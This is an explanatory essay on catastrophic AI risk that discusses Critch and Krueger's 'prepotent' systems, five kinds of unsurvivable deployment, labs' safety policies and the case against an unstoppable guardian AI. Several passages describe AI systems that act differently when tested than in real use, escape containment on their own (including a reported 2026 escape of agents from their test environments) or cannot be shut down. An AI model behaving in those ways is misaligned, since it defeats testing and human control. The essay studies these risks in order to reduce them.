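| Yearly chance of disaster | Chance of 50 years without one | Chance of disaster within a century | Time until disaster is as likely as not |
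|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 63% | 69 years |
| 0.1% | 95% | 9.5% | 693 years |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 1% | About 6,900 years |

Fifty years without a catastrophe would be unsurprising in every row, including the row where humanity probably doesn't survive the century. A good record over a few decades can rule out a very dangerous system, but it can't show that a system is safe enough to be permanent.

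The yearly risk need not stay constant. If it started at 0.1% and fell by 2% of its value every year, the total chance of disaster would never exceed about 5%. For the risk to keep falling, someone would have to keep finding and fixing the remaining faults. People can do this for aircraft, but with a prepotent system they would depend on whatever influence they had left, or on the system correcting itself. The risk could also rise, for example if the system kept growing.

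This calculation applies to any permanent danger, whether from AI or from people's ability to wage nuclear war. Those who want a prepotent system to protect humanity use it too.

### Five ways to deploy an unsurvivable system

Few developers would release a powerful system without making any effort at safety, so it matters how that effort could fail. Critch and Krueger sort every unsurvivable deployment into one of five types by asking whether one team was mainly responsible, whether the team recognized that the system was prepotent, whether it recognized that people couldn't survive the system, and whether it chose to release it.

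If no single team was responsible, the development was uncoordinated. Each group may have worked hard on the safety of its own product, but nobody worked on the safety of the combination, so e was close to zero for the combined system. Critch thinks the most likely risks are mostly of this type, and said he didn't know how to solve them. He and Krueger want trusted assessments of what publicly available algorithms and hardware could do when people combine them. Without these, they say, the world could accumulate "AI pollution".

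A single team can also fail to recognize that its system is prepotent, in which case its safety work is designed for a less dangerous system. The team may not have checked, may have stopped monitoring the system after release, or may have had all the facts and drawn the wrong conclusion. Testing can make this worse if it selects for systems that look harmless. If developers examine 1,000 designs, 10 of which are dangerous, and their test catches nine, the remaining dangerous design is one their test can't detect. This can happen even if the system isn't trying to deceive anyone. A system that could tell a test from real use might also behave differently in each, and the test results would then be weak evidence of its behavior in use.

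With unrecognized misalignment, the developers know that nobody will be able to stop the system but wrongly think it will be good for people. They may have made an enormous effort but aimed it at the wrong target, or overestimated how well it worked. Critch described this as trying to take over the world and accidentally destroying it. This type most directly threatens anyone who wants to build a benevolent prepotent system.

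In an involuntary release, the developers know the system is dangerous and intend to contain it, but it gets out anyway. Their effort has gone into containment, which doesn't protect people once it fails. Critch and Krueger's examples include a careless mistake, theft by hackers or soldiers, and a system that escapes on its own. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments in 2026, and although they weren't prepotent, their escapes make involuntary release harder to dismiss.

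In a voluntary release, the people responsible know what the system will do and deploy it anyway. They might not care about human survival, might hope to threaten an enemy, or might have been persuaded by bad moral arguments, perhaps ones an AI system wrote. Good safety methods may exist elsewhere, but these people don't use them. Critch considers voluntary release less plausible in the short term than in the long term.

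Races between developers make all five more likely. Teams in a hurry cut back on safety research and security, which makes accidents and theft more likely. One careless team can undo much of what the others achieve. If nine developers each have a 1% chance of releasing an unsurvivable system, a tenth has a 50% chance, and these chances are independent, the total risk is about 54%. Halving the risk from each of the nine careful developers lowers the total only to 52%, while halving the risk from the careless one lowers it to about 31%. The fragility argument therefore refers to *coordinated* effort, since a large amount of work in the best laboratories might change r very little.

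### What developers assess now

Leading AI companies have written policies meant to keep the risks of developing and deploying their models acceptable. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve such policies.

Anthropic's policy once included a threshold that resembled prepotence. MIRI quotes the company's description of a model that could clearly copy itself, accumulate resources and indefinitely avoid being shut down. This is close to Critch and Krueger's condition that people can't stop the system, but it leaves out how much the system would change the world and whether anyone would survive. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped this pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

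Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now relies on a roadmap of planned safety work and on regular Risk Reports, some with external review. In the first report under the new version, Anthropic assessed a few catastrophic risks based on its models' capabilities and the protections in place. An online summary, *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, lists the threats the company considered for Claude Mythos Preview: chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models, autonomy, cyberattacks, and automated research fast enough to compress two years of progress into one.

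OpenAI uses similar categories. Aesop Academy (2026) lists cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control among the risks in the company's governance framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says it applies to models the company has released and, in some cases where the risk comes from getting around oversight, to models it uses internally. OpenAI (2026) says its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted in August that the rules in that older framework were out of date and was rewriting them.

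These categories mostly concern how people might be attacked or lose control. None covers whether people could survive a permanent loss of control. In the terms used above, the companies are trying to keep q low and don't estimate r.

This priority is reasonable, because keeping a system stoppable is better than planning for life under one that isn't, and no company has the theory needed to estimate r. But a company could not use these assessments to justify deliberately deploying a prepotent system. They also leave out most of the type of risk Critch considers most likely, because each company examines its own models and nobody examines what all the companies' models do together.

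A safety case would be hard to make for a prepotent system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Regulators of hazardous industries have used safety cases for decades, and researchers are debating how to adapt them to advanced AI. The method is manageable when the context is limited. A reactor's safety case, for example, can be restricted to a particular site, particular operators and set limits on the reactor's power. For a prepotent system, the context would be the whole Earth for an indefinite period, and the argument couldn't rely on anyone being able to switch the system off.

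### Rohin Shah's reply

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, responded to ARCHES and to Critch's interview in 2020. He was less worried than Critch about dangers from interactions among many people and many AI systems. He argued that governments, regulators and national security agencies already try to prevent such disasters, especially ones that could plausibly cause extinction. He also thought people had usually solved problems of this kind through governance, without much technical research.

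Shah estimated about a 10% chance that AI systems that don't try to do what their users want would cause an existential catastrophe, if people especially concerned about the long-term future did nothing about it. He gave a broadly similar probability for the dangers Critch emphasized. These figures aren't conditional on anyone deploying a prepotent system, so they aren't estimates of r, and a person could accept them and still think r was 90%.

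Shah's reply is better read as a claim about effort. If ordinary institutions respond to danger without being asked, e is never close to zero, and r(0) describes a situation that won't arise. Shah pointed out that American institutions provide roads, water and electricity and have avoided nuclear war. Krueger answered that they were failing on climate change, and Shah agreed that this counted against his view. Shah also said that nearly all his reasons for optimism assumed no huge, sudden jump in AI abilities.

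That assumption matters a great deal here because institutions mostly work by noticing harm and correcting it, and they can do much less once correction is impossible. Shah's argument is a good reason to expect a lower q, but a weaker reason to expect a lower r.

Critch expects companies to learn how to make one AI system serve one user, because they can't sell it otherwise. His co-author Krueger doubted that the profit motive would lead them to solve even this problem well enough or soon enough.

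### Should anyone build a guardian?

Critch thinks nobody should ever make a prepotent AI system, because people would lose the ability to correct their mistakes. He also values having many separate off switches. If half of humanity were destroyed and the survivors could see why, they would very likely do something about it.

Others want a prepotent system because they don't trust people with that control. Since humanity could destroy itself with nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or some other AI system, they would build a machine that nobody can stop and have it protect everyone. Critch says he knows many people who think this, and grants that the reasoning makes sense, but he objects that it is a terrible thing to aim for and miss. If we miss, he says, "we definitely, definitely die". That is probably too strong, since a system with slightly wrong aims might keep people alive in conditions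 they hated but couldn't change.

A simple comparison shows how reliable a guardian would have to be. Suppose all other causes of extinction add up to a 0.1% risk each year. Over a century, that comes to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Suppose also that a guardian would end all those risks at once, but has a chance g of causing extinction itself. Building it lowers the total risk only if g is below 9.5%. The limit changes with the assumptions:

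| Assumption | Largest g at which the guardian is worth building |
|---|---|
| Other risks are 0.1% a year and the guardian ends them all | 9.5% |
| The guardian ends only half of the other risk | 4.9% |
| People could halve the other risk without a guardian | 4.9% |
| Other risks are 1% a year | 63% |
| Losing control for good takes away 5% of the value of surviving | 4.8% |

If the other risks are 0.1% a year, someone who thinks permanently losing control would take away a tenth of the value of surviving should reject even a guardian that never fails. Critch thinks people might decide, after enough reflection, that a system they can't stop is wrong in itself.

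A longer period appears to favor the guardian. Over 1,000 years, the other risks in the first row add up to 63%. But a guardian would presumably also have some chance of failing each year, in addition to any risk from switching it on. For the guardian to lower the total risk, that yearly chance would have to be below 0.1%.

The builders would also have to estimate g correctly. Suppose they calculate that it is 1%, but there is a 10% chance that their theory is badly mistaken and g is really 90%. Their overall chance of failure is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 90%, or 9.9%, which is over the limit. Nearly all of that risk comes from the chance that their theory is wrong. With no theory of global human safety, 90% confidence in such a calculation would be very generous.

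When the other risks total 0.1% a year, waiting adds little risk, and another year of research is worthwhile if it lowers g by more than about a tenth of a percentage point. The case for building a guardian soon therefore depends on the other risks being much higher than in this example, most likely because somebody else is about to release a worse system.

People could get some of the benefits from machines they can still stop. Critch and Krueger describe "existential safety systems", organizations of people and automated tools that would watch for dangerous manufacturing, forecast hazardous inventions, warn of conflicts and send shutdown commands to other systems. They separately suggest giving each member of a diverse committee the authority to begin shutting down a powerful system. But governments could misuse the surveillance, rival states might never agree on who runs it, and shutting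 down many machines at once can be dangerous, just as a hospital can spare one doctor for a day but not all of them. A system that people can stop would also protect them less completely than one they can't, but its great advantage is that its mistakes need not be permanent.

### Does competition make it unavoidable?

Some people think there is no real choice about whether to build such a system. Critch met AI researchers who told him that humanity would of course go extinct, since their field's job was to make things smarter than humans, and that nothing could be done. A less fatalistic version is that if one company or country holds back, another will go ahead, so the careful ones should build it first.

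But every developer can reason this way. If two companies each believe that their own system has a 30% chance of being unsurvivable and their rival's has a 60% chance, both have a reason to hurry, though they can't both be right. More competitors also mean more chances for a mistake. Critch said he would be nervous if ten laboratories were all working on a safe way to take over the world, because one of them might think it had succeeded. If each had an independent 3% chance of wrongly reaching that conclusion, the chance that at least one did would be about 26%.

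Competition affects what companies do. Anthropic's current policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote for OpenAI that no company, industry or government can meet the challenge alone, and asked for mandatory national safety rules. Asking for such rules would make little sense if nothing could restrain competition, although national rules wouldn't bind companies in other countries.

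Companies competing for profits and governments competing for power also have very little reason to build a prepotent system. They need AI that follows their instructions, and a system that reliably obeys an order to stop isn't prepotent. They do have good reason to make AI as powerful as possible while keeping it under their control. The danger is that they won't know at what point they would lose control, and will pass it while trying to stay just short of it.
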